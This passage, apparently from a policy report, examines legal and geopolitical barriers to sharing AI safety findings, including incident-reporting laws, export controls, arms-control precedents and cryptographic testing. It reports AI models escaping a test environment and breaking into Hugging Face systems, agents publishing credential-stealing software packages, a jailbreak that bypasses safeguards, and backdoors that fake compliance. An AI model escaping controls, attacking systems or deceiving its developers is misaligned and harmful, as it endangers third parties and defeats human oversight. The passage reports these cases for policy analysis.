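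However, the guidance gives banks little leverage over AI labs. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It also isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against a bank whose poor management of a model is unsafe or breaks the law. European banks have a firmer basis for making demands, because since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. Lawmakers wrote those rights with cloud computing and similar services in mind, and it is unclear whether a bank could use them to see a model's weights or training data.

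### How careless sharing can end a trade secret

Trade-secret law protects information only while its owner treats it as secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it. An EU directive from the same year sets a similar test.

A lab can lose trade secret protection by sharing too casually. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that someone who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. If an engineer from Lab A described a secret training method at an informal safety workshop, Lab A might be unable to stop other companies from using it, including companies that weren't there.

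Even a signed confidentiality agreement may not protect what a company shares. Convolve, a small technology company, showed the computer maker Compaq and the disk maker Seagate its methods for making disk drives faster and quieter. Their agreement protected information given orally only if Convolve confirmed in writing within 20 days that it was confidential. Convolve didn't confirm some of its disclosures, and in 2013 a federal appeals court held that it had lost its trade-secret claims over them.

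Labs can still share carefully by marking their documents, limiting who reads them and keeping a record of each meeting, but these steps make exchanges slower and more formal. The informal phone calls between steel engineers that von Hippel described would be a risky way to share anything a lab might want to defend in court.

### When a safety finding becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents if they are relevant, proportionate to the case and not protected by legal privilege. If A's engineers write in a memo that the model misreads children's doses in 2% of cases, and the model later harms a child, the family's lawyers can use the memo to show that A knew about the danger. If A had sent the memo to C, they could also use it against C for continuing to use the model. Sharing a finding therefore means that more organisations have to act on it or explain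 why they didn't.

Companies can try to keep an investigation private by having their lawyers direct it, but sharing the results can make that harder. After a data breach in 2019, the American bank Capital One had the security firm Mandiant investigate under its lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, mainly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. Some courts let parties with a common legal interest share privileged documents, but a common interest in safer AI would probably not be enough.

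European claimants have traditionally had less access to a company's documents. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will narrow this difference. It treats software, including AI, as a product and lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court can presume the product was defective.

Some findings also trigger a duty to report them. If a joint project reveals that patients' data has leaked, the GDPR normally gives C 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and HIPAA requires C to notify patients within 60 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise C to define a project narrowly, receive A's conclusions orally or decline to take part.

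Nobody knows how often lawyers give such advice, partly because the advice is privileged. Following it can also be risky, because a company that destroys documents when it expects a lawsuit can face penalties, and failing to investigate a likely danger can be negligent. American courts generally can't treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, so fixing a model is legally safer than many engineers may assume. But that rule doesn't clearly protect the investigation behind the repair, so describing exactly what was wrong with the model is riskier.

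### What labs must report to governments

Legislators have tried to overcome some of this reluctance by requiring labs to report serious incidents. The table shows the main duties.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
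| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | From January 2027 |

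The three state laws are otherwise similar. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's law into line with California's. The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they don't require a hospital or bank that sees a failure to report it. California also requires the largest developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

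An incident in July 2026 exposed gaps in these rules. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Three of California's four incident categories apply only after physical harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence.

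OpenAI did notify the European AI Office, although the AI Act may not have required it to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds companies or courts. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public library of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords.

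Outside evaluators who report a danger have less protection than some of a lab's own staff. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation. A provider working inside a lab could lose its access for doing either.

### Do the reports reach other labs?

California's incident reports mostly stay within government. The state can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law doesn't allow the state to send them to other developers exposed to the same fault, according to LawAI. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the law requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade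 secrets and security before sharing them, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

From January 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the incidents. The summary will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). A lab might learn that several models had escaped their controls in the past year, but not get the technical details it would need to check its own models.

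The European AI Office must also keep the information it receives confidential. It can share some of this information with regulators in other countries, including the United States, but the EU AI Act doesn't create a system for warning other labs. Regulators have legal reasons to be careful about what they disclose. In *Monsanto*, a case about safety data that a pesticide maker had given the US government, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to protect. A regulator could still describe a fault without naming the company or revealing its methods.

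The Hugging Face incident suggests that such warnings would be useful. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the incident became public, other developers quickly found similar incidents at their own firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Public disclosure prompted them to look, which a confidential report to a regulator would not have done. GovAI concludes that current reporting rules don't reliably turn incidents into lessons for the industry.

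Labs can publish more than the law requires. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for disclosing unexpected or worrying model behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. Other labs can use such reports immediately. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI could abandon it if disclosure became too damaging.

California may strengthen its law. The governor has ordered state agencies to recommend amendments, and LawAI proposes that the state collect reports of near misses, investigate incidents and confidentially alert developers with the same vulnerability. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, agrees that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Before the state acts, Congress could override state laws on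 AI development for three years under a draft bill from June, described in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

### How banks share warnings of cyberattacks

Banks compete and have many secrets to protect, but since 1999 they have warned each other about cyberattacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. A bank that detects an attack can send the others details such as the attacker's internet address or a sample of the malicious software.

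The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies legal protection for sharing cybersecurity information, as well as an antitrust exemption. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and preservation of legal privilege. Regulators also can't use the shared data for enforcement. These protections address most of the concerns that would lead a lawyer to advise against sharing information about an AI incident.

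The act is now due to expire on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). People in the industry disagree about how much the uncertainty has mattered. A security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely when the act briefly lapsed in 2025. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", although new organisations may have held back (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Both accounts are plausible, since companies with established partners need less legal reassurance. The banks' exchange was also already 16 years old when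 Congress passed the act, so it began without the act's protection.

Daniel thinks the act's definitions could already cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks. The act's antitrust exemption and other protections probably don't extend to a lab's report that its own model deceived staff, because that is a fault in a product and may not be a cyber threat. Attack data is also easier to separate from personal data than data about AI mistakes is. A bank can usually share an attacker's address without its customers' records, while a hospital may need to share a patient's history to explain an AI system's mistake.

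### How aviation and medicine protect incident reports

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975, but people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, sends alerts about urgent hazards and publishes the reports in a searchable database. The system has received more than two million reports.

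Two legal protections encourage pilots to report to NASA. An FAA rule prevents the agency from using the reports for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and meets certain other conditions. Other pilots can read the reports to learn what went wrong.

AI developers have no equivalent of aviation's protection for those who report incidents. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't protect the company from penalties. LawAI suggests that the EU could adopt a safe harbour like aviation's, or at least treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. In 2025, California's expert advisers proposed that the state model its AI reporting on healthcare and transport (Mondaq, *California Releases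 Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*). The state made reporting compulsory but didn't adopt aviation's protection. Such protection would need limits, because a lab could otherwise report a reckless decision to escape punishment for it. Aviation's system excludes deliberate violations for the same reason.

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of medical errors to an approved patient safety organisation, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports. C could use this protection for AI failures. Patient safety organisations study reports from many hospitals and can share lessons that don't identify patients or staff. But the act restricts who may see the protected reports, so C couldn't simply forward them to Lab A.

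If the AI system is a regulated medical device, the law requires some sharing. When the device may have caused a death, an American hospital must notify both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, it must notify the manufacturer by the same deadline. HIPAA permits these disclosures. The FDA publishes device reports, with patients' identities and trade secrets removed, so competing manufacturers can read them. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor uses to draft notes usually isn't a medical device, so these rules don't cover its failures.

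### Testing a model where the data is

MedPerf, a platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, avoids many of these problems by sending the model to the hospital. Each hospital prepares its data in an agreed format, runs the model on its own computers, reviews the results and decides whether to release them. The test's organisers receive scores, while the scans and patient records stay at the hospital. In one challenge on detecting brain tumours, researchers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 healthcare institutions.

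MedPerf didn't need a special legal exemption. Patients' records never leave the hospital, so the hospital doesn't have to justify disclosing them to an outsider or sending them abroad. It still needs a lawful reason to use the records for testing, and it must check that the results don't reveal anyone's identity, as a score from a group of three patients could.

C could use the same approach to show Lab A how often A's model makes dosing errors on real cases, and E could do something similar with its payment records. A would learn that the model had failed on, say, 4% of cases at C and 9% at another hospital, without seeing the cases. This is enough for a comparison or a warning, but A's engineers would probably need more detail to correct the fault. They could write software that sorts the errors by type and ask C to run it, but that would require another round of review.

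Sending the model to the data also exposes the model. Many medical models are small, and their owners may be willing to give hospitals copies, but a frontier lab would be reluctant to send its weights to 32 institutions. MedPerf has also tested encrypted imaging models inside a secure enclave, which protects the model as well as the data. Trask and colleagues report that the main bottleneck in enclave tests of this general kind is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

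## Why is joint research harder between rival states?

Rival governments usually can't settle a dispute in court the way a hospital and a lab can when they disagree over patients' records. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both accept its authority, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. Suppose state institute D, which has the classified weapons tests, runs a joint test with institute F, its counterpart in a rival state. If F secretly copied a model during the test, D's government could protest, end the project or retaliate, but it couldn't count on a court to make F pay damages or delete the files.

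Intelligence services may also take part, openly or covertly. A Chinese law from 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and American agencies want to know what Chinese researchers are doing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see safety talks as a way to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. These officials were arguing for the talks, but their reasoning could lead Chinese officials to say very little in them.

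Safety findings can also have military uses. If a competitor published a prompt that makes Lab A's model ignore its instructions, Lab A would be embarrassed and would fix the fault. But if Lab A's government used the model to defend military networks, a rival army that knew of the prompt might keep it secret to use in a war.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Rival states face a similar problem in arms control, where they seldom agree to limit their weapons even when an agreement would save both of them money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspectors who check whether a state is complying also learn other things that its rival can use against it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors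 in.

Inspections under an agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement.

Suppose states X and Y agree not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. Y's inspectors visit X's three largest data centres, where they count the chips, read the power meters and check how the machines are connected. They confirm that X has kept its promise, but they also notice that a third of the chips are idle for lack of spare parts and that two of the sites depend on the same electrical substation. Y now knows that X is weaker than it looked and that disabling one substation would cut off most of X's computing power.

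A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows when such an agreement can survive. Let τ be the chance that Y detects an attempt to cheat in a given period, and λ the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. Success is worth G to X, trying costs k, and X loses R, its benefit from the agreement, if Y finds out. Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful attempt becomes obvious at once, so X loses R in that case too. X complies if

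[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × R ≥ λG − k.

With λ = 0.2, G = 100, k = 2 and R = 30, Y needs at least a 50% chance of detecting an attempt. Suppose the agreement is worth 15 to Y, and exploiting the weaknesses its inspectors find would be worth 40τ. Y keeps the agreement only if 40τ is no more than 15, so τ can't exceed 0.375. No level of inspection meets both requirements, so X refuses to let the inspectors in. If X had fewer secrets at these sites, so that the weaknesses were worth only 20τ, the limit would rise to 0.75, and any τ between 0.5 and 0.75 would work.

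AI may be harder to control than this example suggests. A new missile usually becomes visible when its owner tests or deploys it, but a state could keep a new model on a few servers for months. If X could hide a success as easily as an attempt, its chance of losing R would be only τ, and the minimum would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Inspections would then have to be more intrusive, and would reveal more weaknesses.

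Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three historical settings. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. Saddam may also have wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, so the trade-off is probably only part of the explanation.

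Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France feared Germany and wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. But the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

The trade-off is worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian ones, and for sites that hold other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. AI makes arms control hard on both counts, because training a forbidden model can look much like training a chatbot, and one data centre may serve banks, hospitals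 and an army.

However, states can study some foreign AI without permission. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so American researchers can test them on their own computers. Chinese researchers have no such access to the leading American models. American officials could therefore be less willing to trade access, since they already have much of what they would ask for. But they can't learn anything from published weights about the models that Chinese labs have kept private.

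### Four risks in four areas of research

AI safety research can sometimes be done without inspectors or access to a rival's best model. In their paper on geopolitical rivals, Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research separately: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared software and computers.

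For each area they consider four risks. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than its partner. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weak points in a country's power grid. It could also give the rival a chance for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. The table gives their ratings and main reasons.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
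|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system without improving it | Minimal: partners can keep to properties that both already know | Minimal to moderate: chip-based methods may require details of existing hardware | Minimal to moderate: a hidden backdoor could fake compliance |
| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to shared knowledge | Minimal: partners can avoid sensitive topics | Minimal: nobody handles a model, though states sometimes bend standards in their own favour |
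| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can also speed up capabilities research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use it for its own projects, but partners might notice | Moderate: it may reveal details of the national systems it builds on | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or insert a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: techniques that draw out a model's best performance could help a little | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those techniques | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests contain specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing can give access to a model, but partners would probably notice misuse |

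Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to work on together, though they don't advise against the other two. Their ratings are judgements, and all 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so Chinese experts might rate some risks differently. The paper leaves the benefits for later research, and this omission matters most for protocols. Protocols carry little risk because they contain little that is new, and agreeing on one usually requires coordination but no joint research.

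Verification looks safer partly because the ratings cover only developing a method, and much of the danger comes from using it. Researchers from D and F could use public information to design a meter for computing power. But if F's staff then installed the meter in D's data centres, they might see the security systems and the building's layout, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could learn such things by accident.

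The danger of a backdoor in a verification tool is also hard to judge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools as open-source software and paying people to find flaws. AI models have become very good at finding flaws, which should help honest reviewers. But the same models could also help a government find a flaw that everyone else has missed and keep it secret.

Evaluations rate only half a step worse than verification on three of the risks and the same on sabotage. The specific topic probably matters more than the area it falls under. Two rival institutes could compare tests for false or biased answers without revealing much, while joint work on a new security chip could expose secrets about each country's hardware.

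Scientists from rival states already do a good deal of research together, most of which ends in published papers. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

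### Export controls

A lab that wants to share unpublished work with foreigners may need its government's permission. Export controls require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, they can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. The rule generally exempts permanent residents and refugees. People who deliberately break US export law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

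American rules generally don't cover published material or the results of research that scientists intend to publish. Lab A could therefore write an ordinary paper with Chinese co-authors, but might need a licence to send them unpublished training code. China added some AI algorithms to its own list of restricted technologies in 2020, so a Chinese partner could face the same problem.

US export policy on model weights has changed several times. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone can download. That May, the department said it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it.

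On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

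The government didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic said officials were worried about a jailbreak that could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The Commerce Department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to some trusted partners. It withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

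The order lasted less than three weeks, but it showed how far these powers can reach. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented because it controlled access to the models as well as the models themselves. Anthropic would have needed a licence under the order to let a British government tester send Fable 5 even one question. Outside testers might have helped establish how serious the jailbreak was, but many of them are foreign.

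Although the order was withdrawn, labs still don't know what they will be allowed to share in future. With a published threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, a lab at least knows when it needs a licence. But the department can send another letter at any time, so a lab planning a two-year project with foreign partners can't be sure that the project will stay legal.

### Why governments classify weapons tests

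Secrecy laws often also cover tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. An evaluator with no government connection could therefore write a test question that they have no legal right to share.

A test can also be secret even when every fact in it is public. Suppose a dangerous process has 12 steps, and a scientist can find four plausible ways to do each one. That makes 4¹², or nearly 17 million, possible combinations. A test that includes the correct answers shows which combination works. The choice of questions can also show a rival which attacks a government hasn't thought of.

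Close allies can sometimes exchange such tests because they have agreements to protect each other's secrets and can vet the staff involved. D and F have no such arrangement. Each could run its own secret tests and tell the other only whether a model passed, but neither could check whether the other's tests were any good. Secrecy about nuclear weapons may matter less when both countries already have them, since the main danger then is that the material reaches someone else. In biology and cyberattacks, each side may have more to learn from the other.

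A government can help a lab without showing it a classified test. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US agency that oversees the country's nuclear weapons to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share. Two rival governments could try something similar, but neither would know what the other had left off the list.

### Joint tests and official talks

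Governments have tested models together mainly with friendly countries. Britain and the United States jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. That November, the international network of AI safety institutes, now the AAIMES Network, presented its first joint test. China was not a founding member of the network. Members used software from the British and Singaporean institutes to test Llama 3.1, a Meta model with public weights, on general knowledge, made-up answers and languages. These choices avoided most of the usual obstacles because the model had no secret weights to protect and the subjects weren't sensitive.

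The American and Chinese governments have mostly held talks rather than done research together. Their leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new round of safety talks.

The two sides made more progress during Xi's visit to Washington that September, when they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the visit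 produced no formal AI agreement.

American officials hoped that the next round, in November, would include some technical work. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would exchange methods for testing models and set up a direct line for serious incidents. Exchanging methods would bring them closer to joint safety research than anything they had done before, though neither would have to show the other its models.

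By mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two countries also need to agree on what counts as an incident. For example, the July escape of OpenAI's models fell below California's reporting threshold, but Chinese officials might have set a lower one. Bucknall and colleagues list a shared definition of an AI incident among the protocols that rivals could work on, and the two countries could use one immediately.

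Donald Trump and Xi disagreed about regulation when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

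Unofficial meetings have often been more technical than official ones. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese scientists meet without speaking for their governments, and they have proposed verification as a subject for joint research. They can discuss ideas that officials would need clearance to discuss. But they can't promise access to anyone's models, and they must follow the same export rules as everyone else.

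### Three precedents from nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union had worse relations than Washington and Beijing do now, and they still did some technical work together. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials, who judged the size of explosions from distant seismic readings, later suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. The hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries shock waves better than the ground in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were.

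In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each took their own instruments to the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion there. The Americans put a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The results helped the two countries agree on how to check compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which finally came into force in 1990.

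The experiment was possible because the dispute concerned one number, which both sides could measure without examining the bomb's design. AI has no equally good measure. Computing power is the nearest, but two labs can use the same amount and produce models with very different abilities. Rival institutes could still copy the experiment's basic idea by running the same test on the same public model and comparing results. If their scores differed, the institutes would learn something about their methods without either giving up a secret model. The AAIMES Network has already shown this is practical among friendly countries.

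Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, offer a different precedent. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained from sharing the designs even if it got nothing in return. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

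Some AI safety advice meets both of the conditions that allowed the United States to share the locks. For example, a lab can explain in a few sentences how to avoid training a model in ways that make its written reasoning misleading. Many other methods are harder to separate from secrets. A technique that stops a model from lying may depend on unpublished details of the model's training, and may also make the model more useful to an army. Each method therefore needs to be checked separately.

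The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to observe military activity. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviets refused, and the treaty was signed only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. To balance transparency against security, it limited what the cameras could see by requiring certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The host country could also inspect the aircraft before a flight or supply one of its own. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists it among the treaties that states have since abandoned. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

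An AI version would need an instrument that reported one agreed fact, such as how many operations a training run had used, and hid everything else. Both sides would have to trust the instrument and whoever made its chips. A camera can photograph an airfield from above, but an instrument in a data centre can monitor only the machines its owner has connected to it, so the owner could train a forbidden model somewhere else.

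### The case against working with a rival

Some people consider even limited cooperation too dangerous. A country that is ahead has more to lose, because even an equal exchange of knowledge can narrow its lead. Bessent argues that American labs need to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his government also moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. He sees no conflict between this competition and the agreement on military AI, which does not require either side to share technology.

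Sceptics can also point to the US agencies' claim, which China rejects, that six Chinese companies distilled American models. If that is right, a Chinese partner in joint research might treat any access as another source of training data. Chinese officials also have reason to be suspicious, because former American officials openly describe safety talks as useful for learning about China's weaknesses.

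Sceptics can point to a worse example than distillation. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. The treaty had no routine inspections, and biological research, like AI, has so many peaceful uses that the Soviets could hide the programme behind civilian institutes. An AI agreement that nobody could check might similarly slow down only the side that kept it.

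Supporters of cooperation reply that rivals don't need to like each other to work together. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, states have managed arms control in tense times as well as calm ones, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Coe and Vaynman's argument also implies that good enough monitoring can replace trust, provided it doesn't reveal too much.

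The sceptics' case is convincing for model weights, unpublished training methods and weapons tests, where a single betrayal could do lasting damage. It is much weaker for comparing tests on public models, because the rival already has them. Avoiding all contact also carries risks. American companies build products on Chinese models and would want to know if a Chinese institute found a hidden fault in one.

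## Can secure hardware and cryptography take the place of trust?

Two parties can sometimes calculate a result from their secrets without showing the secrets to each other. If this worked well for AI models, Lab B could run its deception tests on Lab A's unreleased model, and rival institutes could compare weapons tests, with much less to fear from a dishonest partner. Multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs use only mathematics but are still slow on large models. Secure enclaves use special chips and are much faster. In 2026 Google let two outside organisations test one of its models in an enclave.

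### Multi-party computation

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. One solution uses ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a whole number of millions between 1 and 10. Alice goes alone into a room with the boxes and puts a note in each. The note reads "Alice is richer" if her fortune is greater than the number on the box, and "Alice is not richer" if it isn't. Bob then goes in alone, keeps the box that matches his own fortune, peels off its number and destroys the other nine unopened. They open the remaining box together, and both learn the answer. Alice can't tell which box Bob kept, and Bob never saw the other notes.

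Secure multi-party computation replaces secure hardware with encrypted messages. In principle it works for any calculation, including running lab A's model on lab B's questions. A neural network mostly multiplies weights by activations and adds up the results. Each lab splits its secret numbers into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and sends one part to the other lab. Adding two secret numbers is easy because each lab can add the parts it holds.

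Multiplying a weight w by an activation h takes more work. The labs first prepare two random numbers, u and v, and their product uv, all split in the same way so that neither lab knows them. They then reveal only the differences s = w − u and t = h − v, and use the fact that

w × h = st + sv + tu + uv.

If w is 3, h is 5, u is 7 and v is 2, the labs see w − u = −4 and h − v = 3, and the right-hand side is −12 − 8 + 21 + 14 = 15, which equals w × h. The differences don't reveal w or h because neither lab knows u or v. Each lab calculates its own part of the answer, and they combine the parts only at the end.

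A large model needs billions of multiplications for every token, so multi-party computation requires the two sides to exchange many messages. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on a machine that both sides trusted, in an enclave, and by multi-party computation. With Llama2-7B, a small open model, each question took 0.053 seconds on the trusted machine, 0.054 seconds in the enclave and 12.3 seconds by multi-party computation. At those speeds, all 5,153 questions would take under five minutes in the enclave. Multi-party computation would take about 17.5 hours and send nearly 200,000 gigabytes between the two sides. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a slower system that needs about five minutes per token for a model of similar size.

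Cryptographic protection is much less practical for bigger models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) estimates that running a model with 70 billion parameters this way takes 1,000 to 100,000 times the resources of running it normally. Each token would require 18 to 58 gigabytes of traffic, which would take 24 to 77 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection.

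Multi-party computation also gives less protection than its users might hope. As Rajore and colleagues point out, both sides have to know the model's architecture, and the fastest systems assume that each side follows the procedure. The procedure can't check its inputs either, so a lab could supply the wrong model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

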